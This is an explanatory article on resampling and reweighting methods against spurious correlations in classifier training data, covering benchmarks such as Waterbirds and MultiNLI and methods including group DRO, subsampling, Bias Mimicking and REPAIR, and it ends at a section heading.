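# Resampling against dataset bias: changing how often biased attributes appear, in the data and in latent space

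## What is dataset bias, and what does resampling change?

Dataset bias is a statistical link, in a classifier's training data, between the label and a property of the input that does not define that label. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, and it tends to learn whatever property makes the sorting easy. Resampling methods address this bias by changing how often each kind of example appears in training. They drop some examples, repeat or weight others, or make new ones.

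Dataset bias is also discussed under the names shortcuts, group robustness and simplicity bias (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*). It is different from two other things called "bias" in machine learning: the built-in assumptions that every learning algorithm needs, and a kind of parameter inside a neural network (Parraga, More and colleagues, 2022, *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*).

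### Waterbirds

The standard test case is a set of bird pictures called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it to test group DRO, a training algorithm that concentrates on whichever group of examples has the highest loss. They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards) from landbirds, which means every other species in the collection. The backgrounds show either ocean and lakes or bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds sit on water and 95% of the landbirds sit on land, which gives these counts:

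| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Some papers report these numbers with both the birds and the backgrounds swapped. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) have the same assignment. But Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, name waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. The tables in *ExMap* (2024) and in LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar's *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) agree with them. The error should not affect any experiment, since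 training code reads the labels from the data, but it leaves readers thinking that waterbirds are the common class, when landbirds make up 77% of the training images.

In this example the label is the kind of bird, and the background is the *spurious attribute*, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. A *group* is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. The 4,555 images whose background fits the bird are *bias-aligned*, because the spurious attribute predicts the correct label for them, and the other 240 are *bias-conflicting*.

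A model that used only the background, predicting "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. It would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, but these two groups make up only 5% of the data, so the errors would barely lower the average. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy a model has on any group, which would be zero for this model.

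Ordinary training, formally called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), chooses the model parameters θ that minimise the mean loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. Nothing in that objective refers to the background. Ye and colleagues explain that a model trained by ERM will prioritise an attribute that is closely correlated with the label and easier to learn than the features that define the label. Relying on such an attribute isn't a mistake on new data that resemble the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off, in a linear regression setting, between a model's reliance on the spurious feature and its test loss, so some reliance can help as long as the correlation holds.

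Real networks judge partly by the bird and partly by the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, by ERM until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. *ExMap* tested reliance on the background more directly by removing the backgrounds from the pictures, and the accuracy of an ERM model fell from 98.1% to 44.2%. Part of that fall may come from how unusual a bird looks with no scenery around it, but a network that judged by the bird should not lose more than half its accuracy.

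These figures depend on how training settings are chosen. Idrissi and colleagues trained plain ERM with the same kind of network, tried 50 random combinations of settings, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set (labelled examples held back for such choices). It reached 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group, so a method that beats 60% may only be outperforming poorly tuned ERM.

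Average accuracy also depends on how the test groups are weighted. The test set holds 2,255 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each, so the background-reading model would score exactly 50% on it. Sagawa and colleagues weight each test group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which brings the same model back to 95%. The validation set has the same even split of backgrounds within each class. LaBonte and colleagues warn that methods that train on validation images can therefore improve without any explicit balancing. They also note that some of the bird labels are known to be wrong. Despite these problems, *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) still used the dataset as its real-data test.

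### Four more benchmarks

CelebA consists of celebrity faces, and the task is to predict whether the person is blond. The spurious attribute is gender. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to predict whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Its spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, because the people who wrote the contradictions often used such words. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is any mention of certain identities (male, female, LGBT, Black, white, Christian, Muslim, other religion). Some papers keep those eight categories separate, so two results on CivilComments are not always comparable.

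Colored MNIST is the name of several datasets of handwritten digits with an added colour that is correlated with the digit. In *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) correlate the background colour with the digit and vary the share of bias-conflicting images from 0.5% to 5%. *ExMap* uses two classes, low digits and high digits, coloured red or green.

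| Benchmark | Label | Training examples, by spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond | 22,880 women; 1,387 men |
| | Not blond | 71,629 women; 66,874 men |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 57,498 without negation; 11,158 with |
| | Entailment | 67,376 without negation; 1,521 with |
| | Neither | 66,630 without negation; 1,992 with |
| CivilComments | Toxic | 12,731 without an identity; 17,784 with |
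| | Not toxic | 148,186 without an identity; 90,337 with |
| Colored MNIST (*ExMap* version) | Digits 0 to 4 | 254 red; 25,284 green |
| | Digits 5 to 9 | 24,231 red; 231 green |

Do and colleagues offer a definition that fits all of these. A dataset is biased when p(y | a), the frequency of label y among examples with spurious attribute a, differs markedly from p(y), the label's overall frequency. In Waterbirds, landbirds appear in 77% of all training images, but in 98% of those with a land background and 15% of those with a water background.

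Dataset bias is different from class imbalance, which means only that some labels are more common than others. Although MultiNLI has three classes of almost equal size, it is still biased: contradictions make up a third of all pairs but 76% of those with a negation word. Waterbirds has both problems. The link between attribute and label also varies considerably in strength. In CivilComments, the toxic share rises only from 11% overall to 16% among comments that mention an identity, so an identity mention is a far weaker clue to the label than a forest background is in Waterbirds.

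### Averages under another distribution

All resampling rests on one line of algebra. Let p(z) be the frequency of an example z in the training data. Let q(z) be its frequency in the *target distribution*, meaning the frequencies of labels and attributes that the resampling is meant to produce. Then for any loss ℓ(z):

Σ q(z) ℓ(z) = Σ p(z) · [q(z) / p(z)] · ℓ(z)

The left side is the average loss under q, and the right side is an average under p in which each example counts q/p times. So anyone who has data from p and wants a model that does well on average under q can train on that data with weights q/p. This is called importance weighting, and *Mandoline* (2021) traces it to a 1952 statistics paper by Horvitz and Thompson. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) reviews its many later uses. Conversely, as Sagawa and colleagues note, training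 on p with weights w amounts to training on a distribution proportional to w times p. Any set of weights therefore implies a target distribution, however the weights were chosen.

Suppose the target for Waterbirds is four groups of equal size, so that each makes up one quarter of the data. Dividing one quarter by each group's actual frequency gives a weight of 0.34 for a landbird on land, 1.1 for a waterbird on water, 6.5 for a landbird on water and 21.4 for a waterbird on land. Under these weights, the model that classifies by background is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

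A target with unequal groups can also make the background uninformative about the bird. Do and colleagues weight each example by 1/p(y | a), which is 63.5 for a waterbird on land and 1.02 for a landbird on land. This gives landbirds and waterbirds equal total weight on each background, but land scenes still hold 74% of the total weight, as they did in the original data. The right target depends on where the model will be used.

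The weights can either multiply each example's loss or set its chance of being drawn. The two are equivalent in expectation, but Do and colleagues found that weighting the loss often worked better in practice, which they attributed to weighted draws repeating some examples and missing others. *Oversampling* draws examples from small groups more often than they occur. *Subsampling* removes examples from large groups until the sizes match, which in Waterbirds means keeping 56 images from each group and training on 224, under 5% of the set. All of these methods can target the same four equal groups, and the algebra doesn't show which works best because it concerns averages, not how much a network can learn from few examples. With any of them, the network has only 56 images of waterbirds on land to learn from, and those images carry a quarter of the weight once the groups are balanced.

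### Missing combinations

The ratio q/p is undefined where p is zero and q is not. In the terminology of *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023), the *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs and labels with a probability above zero. A change of support between training and use is a different problem from a change of frequencies within the same support.

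*Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) includes a series of Waterbirds variants that illustrate the limit of resampling. When 99% of the birds match their backgrounds, the training set has 9 landbirds on water and 8 waterbirds on land, compared with about 865 images in each matching group. Weights of around 100 on the mismatched images could still balance the groups in theory. At 100%, both mismatched groups are empty. A model that identifies the background perfectly and one that identifies the bird perfectly then give the same answer on every training image, so no set of weights can favour one over the other.

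This also happens outside constructed benchmarks. In a collection of skin-lesion images, coloured patches appear only in pictures of benign lesions. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) had to create the missing group, malignant lesions with patches, by adding patches to 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing. *Bias Mimicking* (2022), which argues for sampling methods and proposes a new one, acknowledges that it is unclear how such methods could handle a class whose examples all come from one sensitive group.

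### Two questions that sort the methods

Where does a method measure frequency, and what does it then change? The answers sort almost everything in this literature.

Attribute frequency is simplest to measure from labels. If the background of every image has been recorded, we can count how often each one appears. Besides the cost of labelling, the drawback is that only recorded attributes get balanced. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) makes this objection about social bias, where resampling aims to make an image attribute as common within each protected group of people as it is overall. The paper observes that this fails for unlabelled attributes and for combinations that involve them.

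When bias labels are missing, a model's errors can substitute for them. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains an ERM model briefly and then repeats the examples it got wrong. This assumes that an undertrained model relies on the shortcut and so fails mostly on bias-conflicting examples. Do and colleagues train a classifier to rely on the bias as much as possible, and treat a low probability for the correct label as a sign that an example is rare. *REPAIR* (2019) learns a sampling probability for each example so that a given representation of the data predicts the labels less well.

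Other methods measure frequency in a *latent space*, the space of internal vectors that a trained network computes from its inputs. Similar inputs tend to lie close together there, so an example with few neighbors is probably rare. The debiasing autoencoder, for example, samples such examples more often.

Most methods change only how often they draw real examples. Others work on latent codes, which are vectors that a network turns into new examples. A face generator, for instance, turns a random vector into an image of a face. If random vectors yield too few faces of some kind, *Sampling Strategies for Mitigating Bias in Face Synthesis Methods* (2024) proposes sampling the latent space unevenly so that the attribute values appear equally often. Ye and colleagues describe a method that edits the codes instead. One encoder captures an image's bias features, another captures the features that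 matter, and swapping vectors between images produces extra bias-conflicting examples.

"Latent-space resampling" can mean either redrawing real examples according to their rarity in a latent space or generating new examples from latent codes. If the data contain no waterbird on land, redrawing cannot add one, but altering a latent code might, provided the network can generate a combination that was absent from its training data.

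## How is a dataset rebalanced when the biased attribute is labelled?

If the background of every Waterbirds image is labelled, the weights follow from a target distribution and the number of images with each of the four combinations of bird type and background. The target is a choice, usually between making the four groups equal in size and making the label and the attribute statistically independent while keeping the overall frequency of each.

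### Equal groups or independence

To make all groups equal, each example in group g gets the weight

n / (G · n_g)

where n is the number of training examples, G is the number of groups and n_g is the size of group g. To make the label y independent of the attribute a, each example gets the weight

p(y) · p(a) / p(y, a)

Multiplying this weight by the group's actual frequency p(y, a) gives p(y) · p(a), which is how often the combination would occur if bird and background were independent. Summing that product over backgrounds gives p(y), and summing it over birds gives p(a), so landbirds still make up 77% of the data and land scenes still make up 74%.

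Do and colleagues use the weight 1/p(y | a). Multiplying it by p(y) gives p(y)/p(y | a), which equals the independence weight, p(y) · p(a)/p(y, a). The factor p(y) keeps the classes in their original proportions.

For waterbirds on land, p(y) is 0.232 and p(a) is 0.741, so independence would put 17.2% of the data in this group. Its actual share is 1.17%, and the ratio is 14.7. The same arithmetic for all four groups gives:

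| Group | Images | Weight for equal groups | Weight for independence | Share under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 57% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 20% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 0.27 | 6% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 | 14.7 | 17% |

The equal-groups target slightly raises the weight of waterbirds on water, because waterbirds are the rarer class and the target doubles the class's total share. The independence target lowers it, because each class keeps its share and any weight that waterbirds on land gain must come from waterbirds on water.

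Under either target, the background carries no information about the bird, since bird and background are also independent when the four groups are equal. The targets differ in the base rate. When the bird can't be identified, a model trained for independence should predict "landbird", which would be right 77% of the time, while a model trained on equal groups should favour neither answer. The base rate is useful if the mix of birds will be the same in use, but worst-group accuracy doesn't reward using it, because a model that always predicts "landbird" scores zero on both waterbird groups. This is probably why work judged by worst-group accuracy mostly aims for equal groups.

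The choice between equal groups and independence makes a moderate difference to the weights on Waterbirds and a large one on MultiNLI. Only 7% of MultiNLI's sentence pairs contain a negation word, but they make up three of the six groups, so making the groups equal gives these pairs half the total weight. The rarest group then gets a weight of 22.6, whereas independence requires no weight above 3.2.

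### Dropping or repeating examples

Idrissi and colleagues named four simple balancing methods SUBY, SUBG, RWY and RWG. SUB stands for subsampling and RW for reweighting, by which they mean changing each example's chance of being drawn, not its loss. Y stands for balancing the labels and G for balancing the groups.

- **SUBY** drops examples from the larger classes until every class is as small as the smallest.
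- **SUBG** does the same with groups.
- **RWY** keeps every example but draws them so that each batch contains, on average, equally many from each class.
- **RWG** draws them so that each batch contains, on average, equally many from each group.

SUBY and RWY balance the classes without attribute labels, but they don't remove the bias. SUBY leaves 1,113 birds in each Waterbirds class, and 95% of each class still appears on the matching background. It keeps about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. RWY keeps every bird but gives each landbird a weight of 0.65 and each waterbird a weight of 2.15. Of the two bias-conflicting groups, waterbirds on land therefore count for more and landbirds on water count for less.

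SUBG breaks the link between the label and the biased attribute, but it discards data, and how much depends on the size of the smallest group. It keeps 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds, 5,548 of 162,770 images on CelebA, and 9,126 of 206,175 pairs on MultiNLI. It keeps a larger share of CivilComments, 50,924 of 269,038 comments, if the only attribute is whether a comment mentions any identity. Idrissi and colleagues drew the subsample once, before training, so the model never trained on the rest.

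RWG balances the groups by repeating examples from the rare ones. In 4,795 draws from Waterbirds, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while each landbird on land appears about once in three sets of 4,795 draws. Weighting the loss avoids this repetition but makes the training steps uneven. An ordinary batch of 128 images contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about one batch in five contains none. When one appears, its gradient is multiplied by about 21. With RWG, a batch of 128 would contain about 32 images from each group.

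The evidence on whether resampling or loss weighting works better is mixed. *Bias Mimicking* reports that loss weighting trained so poorly on one dataset that the learning rate had to be lowered from 0.1 to 0.0001, and the results still lagged. Do and colleagues preferred loss weighting, but their weights could run into the thousands, so they rescaled them to a maximum of 10. The scale of the weights may partly explain the disagreement, because large weights produce large training steps unless something else shrinks them.

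### Group DRO: weights that follow the loss

All the weights so far come from counts and stay fixed during training. A small group might be easy to learn, however, and a large one hard. Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (mean loss on group g)

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights summing to 1. At each step it does the following:

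1. Draw an example from a randomly chosen group and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small constant.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1 again.
4. Update the model on that example, with the gradient multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the loss on one group exceeds the loss on another by 1. Each time both groups come up, the ratio of their weights grows by about 10% (a factor of e^0.1), and after ten such rounds it is 2.7 times as large. As the loss on the higher-loss group falls, its weight stops growing relative to the others. Earlier work picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found the gradual version more stable. The gradual version adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

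Training with fixed weights can give the same solution as group DRO if the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that it has a single bowl shape. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some target distribution then exists for which ordinary weighted training gives the group DRO solution, but finding the right weights means solving the group DRO problem first. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter. A compromise value of the parameter keeps both losses at or below 0.6, but no weighted sum of the two losses has its minimum there. Every choice of weights leads to a solution that does well on one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

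Group DRO works only when some group has a high training loss. When Sagawa and colleagues trained large networks until they fitted every example, group DRO reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst CelebA group, the same as ERM. A much stronger penalty on large parameters kept the networks from fitting every example, and accuracy on the worst group rose to 86.7%.

Models also generalise worse on small groups. On Waterbirds, even with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test images on the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where C is a tuned constant. At the best value on Waterbirds, C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training has to push the small group's loss well below the large group's. Worst-group accuracy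 rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

They also tested a proxy for the attribute label. On CelebA, they replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true labels and 37.8% for ERM. A proxy can therefore recover most of the benefit, at least when it is as closely related to the spurious attribute as lipstick is to gender.

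In a tuned comparison, Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with sampling every group with equal probability, as RWG does. Group DRO scored higher on Waterbirds (91.4% versus 88.0%) and CelebA (88.9% versus 83.3%). On MultiNLI, group DRO scored 77.7%, while equal sampling scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%.

### Simple balancing against group DRO

In 2021 Idrissi and colleagues asked how much of the progress in this field simple balancing could match. They tested seven methods on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments: ERM, the four balancing methods, group DRO, and Just Train Twice, which repeats the examples that a briefly trained model gets wrong. They trained each method on each dataset with 50 random combinations of settings, five times per combination, for a total of 7,000 runs. They kept the combination and the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation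 set. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| SUBY | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
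| RWY | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| RWG | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| SUBG | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best mean, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, the same as RWG, and SUBG averages 82.2%. A significance test found no difference among the three methods that train with attribute labels, except on MultiNLI. So on three of the four datasets, SUBG, which discards most of the data, worked as well as Group DRO, which was designed for this problem.

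MultiNLI also gives a rough measure of the noise in these figures. Its three classes are so nearly equal in size that SUBY removes only 309 of the 206,175 pairs. This makes SUBY practically the same method as ERM, yet their scores differ by 2.7 points. Luck in the search for settings can evidently produce a gap that large on one dataset, so the 0.4-point difference between the means of SUBG and RWG is no basis for ranking them.

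SUBY did badly overall, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. They suggest that it may discard the few examples from the worst group. That is plausible for Waterbirds, where SUBY discards two thirds of the landbirds on water, but it can't explain the MultiNLI result and looks doubtful for CivilComments. On CivilComments, SUBY would still keep every toxic comment and about 11,600 non-toxic comments that mention an identity, and RWY, which has the same class-balanced target, scored 16 points higher.

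### The MultiNLI exception

Group DRO beats balancing by more than eight points on MultiNLI, which agrees with the earlier result from Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that this happens because negation words are too rare to dominate. In their view, a classifier has to learn other features to handle the 93% of pairs without a negation word, and it needs a lot of data to do so. SUBG discards most of the data, and RWG with early stopping leaves much of it unused, whereas group DRO can correct a mild correlation with a milder shift in the weights. As support, they show one pair of sentences that group DRO classified correctly and the balancing methods did not, which they say they picked for illustration.

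The conjecture is reasonable, but the choice of target may matter as much as the choice of method. RWG and SUBG both aimed at equal groups, which puts half the weight on 7% of the pairs. Aiming for independence instead would have removed the same correlation with weights between 0.44 and 3.2. Neither team tried this on MultiNLI, so their results don't show how much of group DRO's advantage it would recover.

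### Training time and the choice of model

In the same benchmark, Idrissi and colleagues also reported how long an epoch (a pass over the training set) takes and what happens when the validation set has no attribute labels. In that case, they could only choose the settings and stopping point by average validation accuracy.

| Method | Mean worst-group accuracy, validation attributes labelled | Mean, not labelled | Median minutes per epoch |
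|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 | 74 |
| SUBY | 69.6 | 45.2 | 19 |
| RWY | 76.2 | 63.1 | 39 |
| RWG | 78.4 | 61.2 | 33 |
| SUBG | 78.8 | 68.4 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 39 |

SUBG may not always train faster than RWG. Its epochs are shorter because it discards most of the data, but its best runs took more of them. On Waterbirds, the best SUBG model came after about 175 epochs and the best RWG model after 3. If an epoch of SUBG is one pass over its 224 images, SUBG processed about 39,000 images and RWG about 14,000, so SUBG was slower. On CelebA, SUBG processed about 45,000 images and RWG about a million. Subsampling seems to save time mainly when the original dataset is large.

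The accuracy columns show that attribute labels help more in the validation set than in the training set. With no attribute labels, ERM scores 57.9%. Labelling only the training set and using SUBG raises this to 68.4%. Labelling only the validation set and keeping ERM raises it to 73.5%, even though the validation set is normally much smaller. Labelling both sets and using SUBG gives 78.8%. Choosing models by average accuracy can favour those that rely on the spurious attribute, and so undo what the training step achieved.

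SUBG and group DRO already need attribute labels for training, and some of that labelled data could be held back for validation, so the column without validation attribute labels matters most for ERM, RWY and Just Train Twice. The size of the gain from validation labels is also less certain than it looks. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately gave the Waterbirds validation set an even split of backgrounds, which real validation data would not have. They expect tuning on a skewed validation set to be harder and noisier, since the worst group would contain only a handful of examples.

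SUBG lost the least accuracy when the labels were missing. It was also the only method that performed nearly as well after Idrissi and colleagues removed early stopping and strong regularisation, because the benefit of weighting tends to fade as a large network trains for longer.

### Bias Mimicking

Subsampling discards data and oversampling repeats it. *Bias Mimicking* presents a method of the same name that tries to avoid both. It relies on the fact that an attribute is independent of the class if its frequencies are the same within every class. Suppose that 95% of landbirds and 95% of waterbirds stand on land. Then knowing that a bird stands on land doesn't help predict which kind it is. Land and water don't have to be equally common, as long as their frequencies are the same in both classes.

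Rebalancing leaves some choice over which class to cut. Bias Mimicking makes one version of the dataset for each class, keeping every example of that class and subsampling the others until their attribute frequencies match its own. A small linear programme, solved in seconds, finds the largest subsample that achieves this match.

The paper did not use Waterbirds, but that dataset makes a simple example. The landbird version keeps all 3,682 landbirds, 95% of which are on land. The same proportion of its waterbirds must be on land, so it keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and only about 3 of those on water. The waterbird version keeps all 1,113 waterbirds, 95% of which are on water. To match that proportion, it keeps the 184 landbirds on water and about 10 of those on land. Within each version, the background does not help predict the bird type. Together, the two versions use all 4,795 images,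 whereas SUBG uses 224.

Training then goes as follows:

1. One network turns every image into features, and each class has its own output that answers yes or no ("landbird or not?"). Each output learns only from the version belonging to its class. All the outputs train the shared features.
2. The scores from these outputs are not comparable with one another, because each output has learned from a different distribution. They are therefore not used for the final predictions.
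3. An ordinary classifier layer is trained on the finished features, using the original data. These data are still biased, so the method blocks this layer's gradients from reaching the features.

The last step assumes that the features no longer carry much of the bias. On CelebA, a little of the bias seems to have returned. When the task was to predict black hair, oversampling the small groups while training the final layer raised the mean accuracy over groups from 87.6% to 88.5%. The paper recommends this oversampling as the default, since it did no harm elsewhere.

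The landbird version of Waterbirds contains 3,682 landbirds and only 59 waterbirds, so using all the data can still leave few waterbirds to compare with the landbirds. If the dataset had no waterbirds on land, this version could contain no waterbirds at all.

The main experiments used four tasks. Two use UTKFace, a set of face photographs, where the label is gender and the spurious attribute is either age or race. The third is predicting blond hair on a version of CelebA that strengthens the link between blond hair and gender. The fourth uses CIFAR-S, which has ten object classes. In five of them 95% of the images are in colour, and in the other five 95% are in grey. The table gives percentage accuracy on the bias-conflicting groups. "Undersampling" is another name for SUBG, and it ran for more epochs so that every method trained on the same number of batches.

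| Task | ERM | Undersampling | Bias Mimicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, age | 47.1 | 69.8 | 79.1 |
| UTKFace, race | 80.8 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| CelebA, blond | 66.3 | 88.5 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-S | 82.8 | 83.7 | 91.1 |
| Mean | 69.3 | 82.8 | 87.0 |

Bias Mimicking's gain over undersampling comes mostly from two tasks, CIFAR-S and UTKFace age. On CIFAR-S, undersampling leaves a tenth of the images, which is apparently too few for learning ten classes, since it barely improved on ERM. The UTKFace age result is less certain because the undersampling figure has a standard deviation of 6.8 points. On CelebA, undersampling was slightly better than Bias Mimicking. Group DRO averaged 85.8% on the same four tasks, close to Bias Mimicking, but needed more tuning.

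*Bias Mimicking* reports that oversampling did worse on all of these tasks. The differences were small on two further CelebA tasks. For predicting a smile, oversampling reached 91.5% on the bias-conflicting groups, undersampling 92.1% and Bias Mimicking 92.3%. For black hair, the figures were 85.6%, 87.3% and 87.8%. Plain loss weighting scored slightly higher than all three on both tasks, with 92.4% and 88.0%, but on CIFAR-S it scored more than 10 points below Bias Mimicking.

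Two ablations (experiments that remove part of a method) suggest that the extra data help. When the subsampled classes kept only a quarter of what the linear programme allowed, mean accuracy over groups fell by 3.0 points on UTKFace age and by 0.9 on CelebA. Training on one of the two versions alone lowered accuracy by at least 2.7 points on UTKFace race, but on CelebA the better single version did as well as both. This fits the main results, where CelebA was also the task on which undersampling lost nothing.

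*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) independently compared 13 methods on three image datasets under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues class four of them, undersampling, oversampling, loss weighting and Bias Mimicking, as methods that change the training data, and this category did best overall. But no single method was best throughout, and rankings shifted so much with the dataset and the sensitive attribute that they suspect many methods are overfitted to the benchmarks used to develop them.

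## How can examples be reweighted when nobody has labelled the attribute?

If the backgrounds in Waterbirds are unlabelled, nobody can count the four groups or weight examples by those counts. The usual substitute is a second model that is too limited or too biased to learn the real task. Examples that this model learns easily are probably bias-aligned, so training should draw them less often and examples it misclassifies more often. The methods differ in how they limit or bias the model and how they compute weights from its errors.

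### REPAIR: a classifier restricted to one kind of feature

In *REPAIR*, Li and Vasconcelos restrict the model to one kind of feature, such as colour. A fixed function turns each input into a vector of these features, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the vector. Let R* be the lowest average loss that such a classifier can reach, where the loss on an example is −log of the probability given to the correct label. Let H(Y) be the entropy of the labels, which is the loss of a classifier that uses only the frequency of each label. The bias of the dataset towards these features is

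B = 1 − R*/H(Y)

It is 0 if the features don't help to predict the label and 1 if they determine it.

If two classes are equally common and an attribute matches the label 95% of the time, H(Y) is log 2, or 0.693. The best classifier gives a probability of 0.95 to the label that matches the attribute, so its average loss is −0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05, or 0.199. The bias is 1 − 0.199/0.693, about 0.71. The same formula, applied to the group counts given earlier, gives 0.69 for the background in Waterbirds and 0.02 for identity mentions in CivilComments.

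REPAIR then looks for example weights that make this number as small as possible:

minimise over w, maximise over θ: 1 − [Σ wᵢ log P(yᵢ | zᵢ; θ)] / [Σ wᵢ log p′(yᵢ)]

Here zᵢ is the feature vector of example i, θ holds the parameters of the linear classifier, and p′(y) is the frequency of label y after weighting. Training alternates between improving the classifier on the weighted data, which gives a better estimate of the bias, and shifting weight towards the examples that the classifier gets wrong, which lowers the bias. In the 95% example, the bias reaches zero when each bias-aligned example weighs one nineteenth as much as each bias-conflicting one, the same weighting that balancing the groups by hand would give.

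Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and Li and Vasconcelos tried four ways of turning the weights into a smaller dataset:

- **Threshold:** keep every example with a weight of at least 0.5.
- **Rank:** keep the half of the dataset with the highest weights.
- **Per-class rank:** keep the half of each class with the highest weights.
- **Sample:** keep each example with a probability equal to its weight.

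For comparison, they also kept a random half.

They tested these rules on a version of Colored MNIST in which each digit's colour comes from a random distribution centred on a colour for its class. Narrower distributions make the colour a better clue to the class. When the bias was strongest, a small network trained on the coloured digits did little better than chance (10%) on the original grey ones. All four rules reduced the colour bias and raised accuracy on grey digits compared with a random half of the data. Thresholding and ranking reduced the bias most when it was strong.

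The second test used videos of human actions. In many of these, a single frame is enough to identify the action, for instance because it shows a pool table, so a model can score well without using motion. Li and Vasconcelos used single-frame features from an image network to compute weights for the videos in Kinetics, a large collection. They trained a video model on the highest-weighted videos, then tested it on 12 action classes that also occur in HMDB51, a collection drawn largely from films. They measured mean average precision, which reflects how well a model ranks videos of each class above the others.

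| Share of Kinetics kept | Mean average precision on HMDB51 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 61.48 |
| 75% | 63.45 |
| 50% | 63.06 |
| 25% | 63.24 |

The gain of about two points is small, and the experiment had no random subset of the same size as a control. Only 7 of the 12 classes improved as the bias fell. A separate test, which did have this control, measured how far a model's features change when a clip runs backwards, which indicates whether the model uses motion at all. Models trained on a quarter of Kinetics scored 3.83 with REPAIR and 3.59 with random selection.

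REPAIR computes its weights on the training and test data together, so that the two still match afterwards. This suits one of its purposes, building fairer benchmarks. On UCF101, another video collection, a model that processes frames one by one beat a model that compares frames, but the order reversed once REPAIR had removed half the videos. Because REPAIR changes the test set too, accuracy on a repaired test set is not comparable with accuracy on the original one. The tests on grey digits and on HMDB51 avoid this problem, because REPAIR did not change those test sets.

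The method also needs someone to name the suspect feature, even though nobody has to label it in each example. Li and Vasconcelos had to decide that colour, or the content of single frames, was the shortcut. A wrong choice could do harm. They point out that a scene classifier may legitimately depend on recognising objects, in which case a dataset with no bias towards objects would be a poor one to learn from.

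### Learning from Failure: two networks trained side by side

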